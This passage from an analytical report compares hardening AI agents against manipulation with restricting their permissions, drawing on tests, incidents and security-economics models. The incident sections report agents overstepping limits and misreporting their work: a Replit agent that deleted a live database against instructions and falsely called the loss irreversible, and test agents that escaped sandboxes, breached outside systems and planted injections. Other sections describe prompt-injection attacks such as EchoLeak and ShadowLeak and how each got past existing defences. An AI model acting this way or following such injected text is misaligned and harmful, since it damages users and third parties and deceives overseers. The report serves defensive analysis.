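The test reused attacks written against the older Opus 4.7, so the 2.7% bound doesn't cover an attacker who practises on Fable 5.1 with auto mode running. Customers may also gain less than the two figures suggest, because the version without safeguards existed only for the test. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs injection probes.

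A separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs has a similar weakness. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The benefit of automatic review was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

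### Separating the proposer from the approver

Companies have long separated duties by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate made of ordinary software checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries out what the gate allows, and an auditor reviews the records. The agent can't change the gate, its rules or the records.

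If an action requires human approval and nobody responds, the gate blocks it. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file that will run. Jing added the single-use and exact-file limits after finding attacks that worked without them. In two of seven tests, the agent got approval for a file, changed its contents and then deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven attacks ran.

The accounts company could do the same with payments. The clerk would approve a particular account number and amount, and the payment system would refuse the payment if either changed afterwards. If the clerk approved only "the Acme invoice", those details could still be changed after approval.

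Jing measured how many disguised attacks and ordinary tasks got through as the design became stricter:

| Design | Attacks permitted (of 117) | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the final drop from 30.8% to 7.7% and for every refusal of ordinary work. It stopped the agent from writing to some folders that the gate allowed, so giving both the same list of folders might prevent some of these refusals.

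The 7.7% is partly an estimate, because Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour for the full test. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) succeeded. But they weren't the five that the model predicted, so the close match between the percentages is partly luck. One real attack deleted a file on another drive, which was impossible in the model.

Jing also counted every request for human approval as granted, in case a subverted agent approved its own requests. A deployment where a person answers could do better, but the study didn't measure how well people would judge those requests. The study had one author and used one Windows computer, so the contribution of each layer is more informative than the exact percentages.

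### When agents can influence each other

Separation of duties depends on the approver being independent. Suppose the accounts company replaces the clerk with a second agent, which reads the assistant's notes and approves payments. The assistant can't approve anything, but an attacker who takes control of it can use its notes to persuade the second agent to approve a payment. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this risk.

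Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes counting the permissions of every agent that a given agent can influence. The method has three steps:

1. Connect two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can send each other messages.
2. Keep only the connections whose combined permissions reach far enough across the company.
3. Follow the remaining connections, and add up everything each agent could do directly or through others.

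The company then checks that no agent's total reach is too wide, that it has authorised every connection, and that no agent can influence an agent that approves its access.

To measure reach, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two resources is

**sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)**

where sensitivity runs from 1 to 2, and D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering meet at depth 1, so two sensitive resources in those departments are about 0.22 apart. Two resources in different Finance teams meet at depth 2 and are only about 0.05 apart.

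The central idea is sound. Clinton's emergency-response agent, for example, used its permission to post in a chat to have another agent write a code fix. The measurements are less convincing, because several of Parisel's assumptions can hide serious risks or exaggerate small ones:

- The company chooses the cut-off for a connection. Parisel's example sets it at exactly the Finance–Engineering distance. A slightly higher cut-off would remove three of the four connections, including both cases where one agent could misuse another's approval.
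- Agents in one department count as close together. At that same cut-off, the method would ignore a Finance agent that prepares payments and another Finance agent that approves them, which is the classic case for separation of duties.
- Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, even if one reads the customer file and the other deletes it.
- Every message channel counts as influence in both directions. If all of a company's agents share one chat, the method may connect nearly all of them and give little help in deciding which to fix first.
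- The model is static and leaves out conditional approvals, so it can't show how much a clerk's check between two agents would help.

Parisel acknowledges most of these limits and presents the method as a way to find arrangements that need review. Parisel uses an invented example and reports no results from a real company.

A company can use the idea without the formula by listing, for each agent that approves something, everything that agent reads and who can write it. If the agent asking for approval is on the list, the company should give the approver an independent source, such as the bank details on file, or have a person decide.

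## What deployment incidents show about each route

Most of the evidence so far comes from planned tests. Incidents on real systems can also show which measures failed and which limited the damage. This section looks at eight cases from 2025 and 2026. Two are researchers' demonstrations on commercial products, and one is a real attempt to steal an access token. The other five had no outside attacker.

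### Data theft by e-mail

In the EchoLeak attack, an e-mail from outside the company got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data through the address of an image, without the user having to click on anything. The attack relied on Copilot's permission to read company content and its ability to display images from the web.

The attack got past all of Microsoft's existing defences, which included both hardening and restrictions. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft's injection classifier, a form of hardening, did not detect the e-mail. One restriction removed links from Copilot's answers, but not links written in a less common format. Another let content load only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

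Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. A tighter list of approved destinations would have stopped this leak even with the model fully manipulated. But Microsoft thought its list was already tight enough, so a company should test its own by trying to send data out through the approved sites.

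The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' controlled tests. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's computers, the request might never appear in the records of the victim's browser or office machines. A customer could have limited which mail the agent saw, but limiting where it sent requests was mostly up to OpenAI.

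### A hidden comment in a bug report

In July 2026, somebody filed a bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code. Human readers saw an ordinary complaint about a crash, but the underlying text also contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display and an agent receives in full. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) report finding the comment in a search of about 143 million GitHub items.

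The comment addressed the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate reports. It claimed the agent was in maintenance mode and told it to use its shell to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Someone who steals such a token can often change the project's code. If the project is a popular coding tool, the thief might then be able to reach the machines of developers who install it, which is why security staff call this a supply-chain attack.

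Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found in bug reports and proposed code changes against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once software had stripped the hidden comments from the text. They ran the replays offline, so the results don't show whether Google's own agent carried out the attacks.

Stripping comments is a form of hardening, but it would break projects' use of hidden text to coordinate their own agents. That use accounted for about two-thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in these items. Restriction would also have worked here. An agent that only compares bug reports has little need for a shell or a token with write access.

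### A deleted database and a crashed service

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that the deletion was irreversible, which was wrong, and Lemkin restored the data.

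An injection filter would not have helped, because no hostile content was involved. Better training might have made the agent follow the instruction and describe the damage accurately. A login with access only to a test copy would have protected the live data whatever the agent did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

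A year later, agents in training at OpenAI crashed an internal service that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the outage began on 4 July and that heavy agent activity caused it. The agents had been using the service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.

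A cap on each agent's requests might have prevented the outage, but it would not have stopped the misuse. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, closed one route and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access.

### Agents under test that reached outside systems

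The best known of several incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment, searched the internet for answers to the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

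Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had a very hard assignment and rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

Untrusted content still played a part. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't run code on another company's systems. Another agent with no authority then posted a go-ahead on the board, and the first treated it as authorisation and continued. Hardening aims to prevent this kind of change in what an agent is trying to do, even though no outsider wrote the message in this case.

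OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a test environment run by another company was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The models may therefore have believed the real systems were part of the exercise, although Anthropic suspects they also explained away evidence to the contrary.

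The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third case in its own tests that July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to plant prompt injections for other people's coding assistants, so a hostile message may now come from another agent.

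Other laboratories were also affected. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists a Meta model that breached an outside company's systems during a test and a model from China's Moonshot AI that left its sandbox to look up answers.

Isolation is a restriction, and it fell short for a different reason at each of the three organisations that published detailed accounts.

| Organisation | Why agents could reach outside | New limits and monitoring | Changes to training, prompts or tasks |
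|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a service inside the sandbox | Stronger isolation, less internet access, and alerts that normally oblige staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes | Training to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Anthropic | A partner's environment was open by mistake | Checks that the environment is sealed, and a classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the run | Prompts that state what is off limits, and checks that each task has a solution |
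| AISI | Staff allowed internet access on purpose | Finer network limits and live monitoring | Checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route |

Each organisation changed more than its sandboxes. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter is only a claim about the world, so a model that finds it false has no instruction to stay offline.

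The closest thing to an experiment comes from OpenAI, which built a test after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI changed both together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

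In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to launch in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent the following month. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests had shown that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

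Lemkin encountered those faults in Replit's agent. Replit responded by limiting what the agent could access, while OpenAI held back the model itself, which only a model's developer can do.

The cancelled release shows that behaviour doesn't improve steadily from one version to the next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra's planned successor then failed to meet the company's standard.

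### Which measure would have helped

The table classifies each case by what would have prevented or reduced the harm. "Work on the model" means hardening it against manipulation or, in cases with no hostile content, training it to stay within the task.

| Case | Permission the agent used | Known loss | Work on the model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Reading company content, showing images | None known | Possibly; the existing classifier missed it | Yes, with a tighter list of destinations |
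| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Reading mail, opening web addresses | None; a demonstration | Possibly | Yes, mostly by the provider |
| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | A shell and an access token | Unknown | Yes, by stripping hidden comments | Yes, by removing the shell |
| Replit, July 2025 | Changing the live database | Data, later restored | Possibly | Yes, with a separate test database |
| OpenAI outage, July 2026 | Use of a shared internal service | An internal outage | Possibly | Probably, with a cap on requests |
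| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A shared service with internet access | Credentials and limited private data | Probably, to judge by OpenAI's later test | Only if stronger than the isolation in place |
| Anthropic, reported July 2026 | An internet connection left open | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Possibly, with clearer instructions | Yes, by checking the isolation |
| AISI, July 2026 | Internet access granted on purpose | No real-world harm found | Possibly | Yes, at some cost to the test's realism |

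Restriction does better than hardening in nearly every row. A company should consider how these cases got on the list before it moves its whole budget to restriction.

### Why the record favours restriction

This result partly reflects hindsight. An agent can do harm only by using some permission, so anyone reviewing an incident can find one whose removal would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether a sensible person would have removed that permission beforehand. In the Replit case they would have, since software teams have long kept test and live databases separate. An agent that looks for duplicate bug reports probably shouldn't have had shell access either.

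The other cases are less clear. Copilot is meant to read company content. AISI's staff had considered internet access and allowed it because agents needed to download tools. OpenAI had already cut off the internet, but its agents got around the block. A company that decides to restrict its agents more after reading about these incidents may still face the same difficult choices.

A replay changes the defence and runs the same situation again, which makes it better evidence than hindsight. The two replays in these cases are OpenAI's, which produced a hundredfold reduction, and Nakibly and Babo's, which removed hidden comments. Neither worked by removing a permission, so work on the model does better in the replays than in the table.

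Successful hardening also leaves little evidence. Because Dziemian and colleagues ran the public competition they studied, they could count about 263,000 failed attempts, roughly 30 for every one that worked. But if an e-mail agent ignores a hostile message and produces the right summary, nobody writes an incident report, and the company may never learn that the message was there. Restrictions prevent incidents too, but a blocked tool call usually appears in a log.

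Researchers' demonstrations also skew the evidence, because security firms look for striking flaws in famous products and can spend weeks on one attack. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak prove that a stranger's e-mail could have extracted private data, but not that criminals were using these attacks.

The laboratory cases have a similar weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off or reduced safeguards that ordinary customers get, and had asked the models to behave like hackers. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An accounts assistant is unlikely to break into another company, but it could still cause trouble by persisting with an impossible task.

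Finally, organisations miss incidents or keep quiet about them. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April 2026, but the company found it only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had earlier warnings, as one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop.

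Victims have even less evidence that an agent was involved. Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents only four days later. A company whose assistant pays a forged invoice may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. The burst of disclosures that summer may therefore have resulted as much from laboratories checking their logs as from any change in how agents behaved.

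The safeguards that limited the damage are firmer evidence, because they don't require guessing what might have happened. Two were outside the agent: Lemkin had a working backup, and in AISI's case a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which is a success for training, but their refusals didn't stop the others.

Scale explains much of this. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory that runs a model that many times should expect several failures, and one may be enough to cause a breach, even though the model would seem safe to someone who uses it a few times a day.

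### How common real attacks are

The first term in the expected-loss formula is the number of hostile inputs an agent receives in a year, which incident reports can't provide. Several groups have instead searched public text for prompt injections.

For their census of GitHub between August 2025 and September 2026, Nakibly and Babo looked for text that the site hides from people, filtered it with two language models and checked every remaining item by hand. They counted an item as an attack only if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. They found 43 attacks in bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, or about one in every 3.3 million, and four more in projects' front-page descriptions.

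An agent that read 50,000 average GitHub items a year would encounter one of these attacks about every 66 years, but a well-known project with a powerful agent should expect far more, because attackers don't choose targets at random. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automated jobs. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project.

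Attacks make up under 2% of the 2,281 pieces of hidden, AI-directed text in the census. The rest includes 345 defensive messages, such as traps for agents that ignore a project's rules, and 374 that set the style of a team's AI reviewer. The overall rate more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. Projects' messages to their own agents grew fivefold in that time, so this rise doesn't show that attacks doubled.

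In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo cite the same study for a rate of roughly 13 per million. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the higher one seems to include injections found through two other search services, outside the 1.2 billion addresses.

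Few of these injections resemble the theft of a customer file. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own pages, and the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Other operators wanted to protect their content, detect AI visitors or improve their reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise such pages, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, a rate reached by smaller models given plain text. When the input included the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

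The most quoted figure on growth comes from Google's own search of Common Crawl, which found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of the injections were crude. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like pranks or experiments, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

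Google expects attacks to increase in both number and quality as agents become more valuable targets. There is some sign of this in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), which reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

All three counts probably miss some attacks. Google and Khodayari et al. both started with lists of known phrases, which an attacker can avoid by choosing other words. Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list on a month of GitHub text, and 116 of its 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. Their own method finds only hidden text, so it would miss a visible persuasive message.

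The studies also count what people have posted rather than what agents read. A hostile page may reach thousands of agents in a day, or none. None of the three studies covered private e-mail, where fraudsters already send false invoices in bulk. The accounts assistant example assumed 100 hostile messages in 50,000, or one in 500. That is more than 6,000 times the GitHub rate, and these studies can't confirm it or rule it out.

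The company can get a better estimate of the attack rate from its own mailbox. Suppose it searches last year's 50,000 messages for hidden text and for instructions addressed to an AI system, and finds none. If the search would catch every attack, the true rate is probably below three in 50,000 (95% confidence), or about three hostile messages a year. Forged invoices written for human readers would need a separate count, because the assistant may pay those too.

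## What security economics says about the choice

The number of hostile messages an agent receives depends partly on whether attackers profit from sending them. A defence that makes attacks unprofitable can therefore reduce the number sent as well as stop some of those that arrive. But somebody has to pay for that defence, and the people best placed to provide it often aren't the ones who would lose money without it.

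### When an attack pays

An attacker has to find a message that works and then send it. Suppose finding it costs *F*, each copy costs *c* to send and succeeds with probability *p*, and each success brings in *T*. An attack on *N* inboxes pays when

**N × p × T > F + N × c**

Hardening makes a working message harder to find and less likely to succeed, so it raises *F* and lowers *p*. Restriction mainly lowers *T*. With invented figures and a sending cost of one cent per copy, the attacker breaks even at these numbers of inboxes:

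| Defence | Cost of finding the attack | Success per copy | Takings per success | Inboxes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20,000 | 1% | $5,000 | About 400 |
| Hardening | $40,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | About 8,000 |
| Restriction | $20,000 | 1% | $500 | About 4,000 |
| Both | $40,000 | 0.1% | $500 | About 82,000 |

A message sent to a single inbox would lose money in every row. Sending it to thousands of inboxes spreads the cost of finding it, and mass mailings can be viable even when each message earns very little. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) cites a spam campaign of 350 million messages that made $2,731 in sales, less than a thousandth of a cent per message.

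One company's restrictions on its AI agent protect that company but hardly deter an attacker who sends the same malicious message to many companies, because the attacker's income depends on all the recipients. If one company in a thousand caps the payments its agent can make, the attack is still profitable. A model that is harder to manipulate lowers the attack's success rate against everyone who uses it. An attacker who wants one particular company's customer file can't spread the cost of the attack over many victims, so that company's restrictions may be enough to make the theft unprofitable.

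Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest between one defender and one attacker. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower than its own, but if the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. By this logic, a payment cap that halves both the company's loss and the thief's takings leaves the comparison unchanged, so it reduces the damage without making the thief more likely to give up. A rule that money can go only to accounts on file may do more, because a misdirected payment then goes to a real supplier instead of the thief.

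### What happens when searching gets cheaper

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), explained why an attacker can beat a much richer defender. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't fit the other figures, but the argument works either way.)

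AI can do much of this searching. We can extend the example by multiplying both sides' testing time by the same amount and assuming that the defender fixes every bug it finds:

| Testing time on both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of these the defender misses | Bugs the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37% | 37 |
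| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.05 |

When bugs become easier to find, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later, once the defender has found nearly all of them. Defenders of AI agents may never reach that point, because a language model has no fixed set of bugs. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successful attacks kept accumulating at a steady rate.

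Recent work suggests that the cost of finding an attack is falling. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google testing system that starts with attacks written by researchers and uses language models to produce more. Ma and colleagues' automated attacker and the criminal tools that Underhill reported also suggest that this cost is falling. This evidence is indirect, since none of it gives the price a criminal would pay for a working attack.

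Google publicly offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate serious breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Someone who expects to make less than the reward by exploiting a flaw would do better to report it, so rewards can discourage the less valuable attacks.

Anderson also suggested ways to escape the attacker's advantage. One is a single fix that removes many bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents a whole class of them. Another is to make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Training a model to resist manipulation is an attempt at the first, but it rarely eliminates a whole class of attack. A payment system that accepts only payees on a short list comes closer to the second, because someone can check the whole list.

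### Who pays and who loses

A developer pays once to train a model that better resists manipulation, and each extra customer can use it at almost no extra security cost. Restricting what agents can do requires every deployer to set its own permissions, and its users have to accept that their agents can no longer do some tasks.

Suppose a $1 million improvement to a model would save each of 10,000 customers $500. The total saving is $5 million, but no single customer would pay for the work. The developer will do it for profit only if it can recover at least a fifth of the saving through prices or extra sales. Each company has to do its own permission review, so a review that saves a company $500 is worthwhile only if it costs that company less than $500.

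Anderson warned of trouble when the people who can protect a system don't suffer if it fails. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash-machine withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

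With agents, the party able to prevent an attack may also not be the one who bears the loss. A developer may lose little when a customer's agent pays a forged invoice. In the gym-booking case, the person who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in the assistant's permissions. Anderson repeats Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else.

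Buyers also have trouble rewarding good security. Anderson borrows the example of a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000, half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. The same could happen with injection filters, since buyers can't easily tell good ones from bad ones. Outside evaluations help less if the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, because the vendor can pick the one with the easiest test. A deployer can check many restrictions more easily, by attempting a forbidden action and seeing whether the software blocks it.

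Varian mainly analyzes what happens when several parties contribute to a system's security and each considers only its own costs and benefits. Two of his cases fit AI agents fairly well.

In the total-effort case, security depends on everyone's combined work. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all of it, and the others free-ride. Model hardening is similar, because customers rely on the developer's work. If the developer ignores part of what its customers gain, it is likely to do less hardening than is best for society.

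In the weakest-link case, security depends on whoever does least. If ten teams in a company run agents that can open the customer file, the team with the loosest permissions determines how safe the file is. When the parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable. A company that keeps adding agents should therefore worry more about its loosest permissions than its average ones.

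Liability rules should differ depending on whether security rests on total effort or on the weakest link. When it rests on total effort, the law can make whoever can prevent failure most cheaply liable for the losses. For a weakness in a model, that would usually be the developer. When it rests on the weakest link, Varian shows that the law also needs a standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. Such a standard would suit permissions, since a regulator or insurer could require a minimum level of restriction.

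In Varian's total-effort model, however, a party that is fully compensated for its losses makes no effort of its own. This does no harm in the model, because the other party can do all the work more cheaply. But a developer can't use training to narrow the permissions a customer gives its agent, and a customer that expected full compensation would have little reason to narrow them itself.

### When users reasonably refuse

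Many restrictions work only if users cooperate, for example by reading approval requests. Herley argues that users who ignore security advice often choose sensibly. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented it completely would be worth following only if it took each user less than a second a day.

The same arithmetic applies to approval requests. A user who gets 20 requests a day and spends five seconds on each will spend about seven hours on them over 250 working days. With a 1% chance of a harmful action each year, the checks save time only if that action would take the user more than about 700 hours to put right.

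Herley's examples concern members of the public, whose banks usually repay their losses. A company has more at stake than its clerk. At $60 an hour, those seven hours of the clerk's time would cost the company about $420. A 1% chance of losing a customer file worth $400,000 is an expected loss of $4,000, so the checks pay for themselves if the clerk catches just over one harmful action in ten. But the clerk may still prefer to approve requests without checking them, because the savings go to the company. Reducing the number of requests or setting aside time for checking would help more than another reminder to be careful.

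### One weakness in every deployment

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If their risks are independent, about ten will lose money in a typical year, for a total of $500,000. If all the risk comes from one weakness in a model they share, the average annual loss is the same, but they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million between them in the other year.

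A company that looks only at its own average loss won't see the difference, so it has little reason to avoid the most popular model. An insurer or bank facing 1,000 frauds in the same week has good reason to care. Using several models would only partly spread the risk, because attacks that beat a resistant model often work on others too, as Dziemian and colleagues found.

A badly set permission usually exposes only the company that set it. Defaults are an exception, because thousands of users may never change them. The weakness in OpenClaw's default Telegram setup, for example, was as widely shared as a flaw in a model would be.

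Shared systems also spread fixes. Parker says that Chrome's automatic updates get fixes to users very quickly. In its tests, Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements or social media posts. This makes sense for a developer, but a company with valuable data still has to consider attacks written only for it.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. In their model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds with no extra spending. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. *S(z, v)* is the chance of success after the company spends *z*. The net benefit of spending is

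**[v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

The company should spend until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly spending lowers the chance of success. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of functions, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

**S = v / (αz + 1)^β** and **S = v^(αz + 1)**

In one of the paper's examples of the first family, β is 1, α is 0.00001, *L* is $400,000 and *v* is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.52, but its answer fits 0.5.) The company should spend $41,421, which is 20.7% of its original expected loss of $200,000. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35%.

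For the second family, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

**ln(w) / w, where w = −αLv × ln(v)**

and ln is the natural logarithm. Whatever the value of *w*, this fraction can't exceed 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb proved that the same ceiling applies to the first family.

The second family also implies that some information is too vulnerable to be worth hardening. With the same α and *L*, spending pays only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. If almost any attack can subvert an agent, the company may do better to remove its access to the customer file. The model does not include that option because it treats the potential loss as fixed.

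The 37% figure isn't a general law. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all the original conditions but call for spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised that share to close to 100%. In these examples, a limited amount of money removes nearly all the risk.

Restricting what an agent can do sometimes eliminates a risk entirely. If a $90,000 project would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, the company should fund it, even though the project costs 90% of the expected loss. The rule of thumb that caps security spending at 37% of the expected loss is therefore better suited to hardening, where each extra dollar tends to reduce the loss by less than the one before.

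Agents also strain several of the model's assumptions:

| Assumption | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|
| Spending doesn't change how often attacks come | Attackers may give up or choose another target |
| There is one threat and one period | Agents face many kinds of attack, and new models and attack methods keep changing the odds |
| Losses are limited, and only the average matters | One leak could close the business |
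| Extra spending has no fixed cost | Separating the model that reads from the one that acts may mean rebuilding the agent |
| Each set of information is a separate problem | One weakness can expose every agent that uses the model |

Willemson notes that the model also leaves out how security spending raises the attacker's costs, so it may undervalue hardening. It can overvalue restriction if the company counts only the price of the software and not the work its agent can no longer do.

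### How browsers combined the two

Like AI agents, web browsers read content from strangers, and a bug can let a hostile page take control of part of the browser. Chromium's *Memory safety*, from the project behind Google's Chrome, traces about 70% of the 912 serious security bugs found since 2015 to mistakes in handling memory.

Chromium relied first on restriction. It runs risky code in a sandbox. A later measure, site isolation, puts different websites in separate processes that the operating system keeps apart, so a hostile page that takes over its own process can't read a banking page in another.

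In 2018, site isolation raised Chrome's total memory use on Windows computers by about 9% to 13%. Phones had less memory to spare, so on Android, Chromium at first limited site isolation to devices with at least 2 GB of memory and to sites that users log into.

Chromium later reported that it was "reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation", because more separation would need more processes than many devices could handle. It concluded that preventing bugs at source had become the cheapest way to stay ahead of attackers. But Chromium's *The Limits of Sandboxing and Next Steps* calls sandboxing necessary, though not sufficient, and says many other applications should still adopt it.

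Android shows how much prevention can achieve. Around 2019, its developers began writing more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory-safety bugs. Google (2024) reported that these bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share then fell below 20%.

The developers didn't have to rewrite all the old code, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in Android's older languages. The gap is very large, though the Rust figure is imprecise because it is based on a single bug.

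The safer language also saved work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Restriction was still useful. The team caught the one Rust bug before release, but even if they hadn't, attackers couldn't have exploited it on devices with Android's protected memory system.

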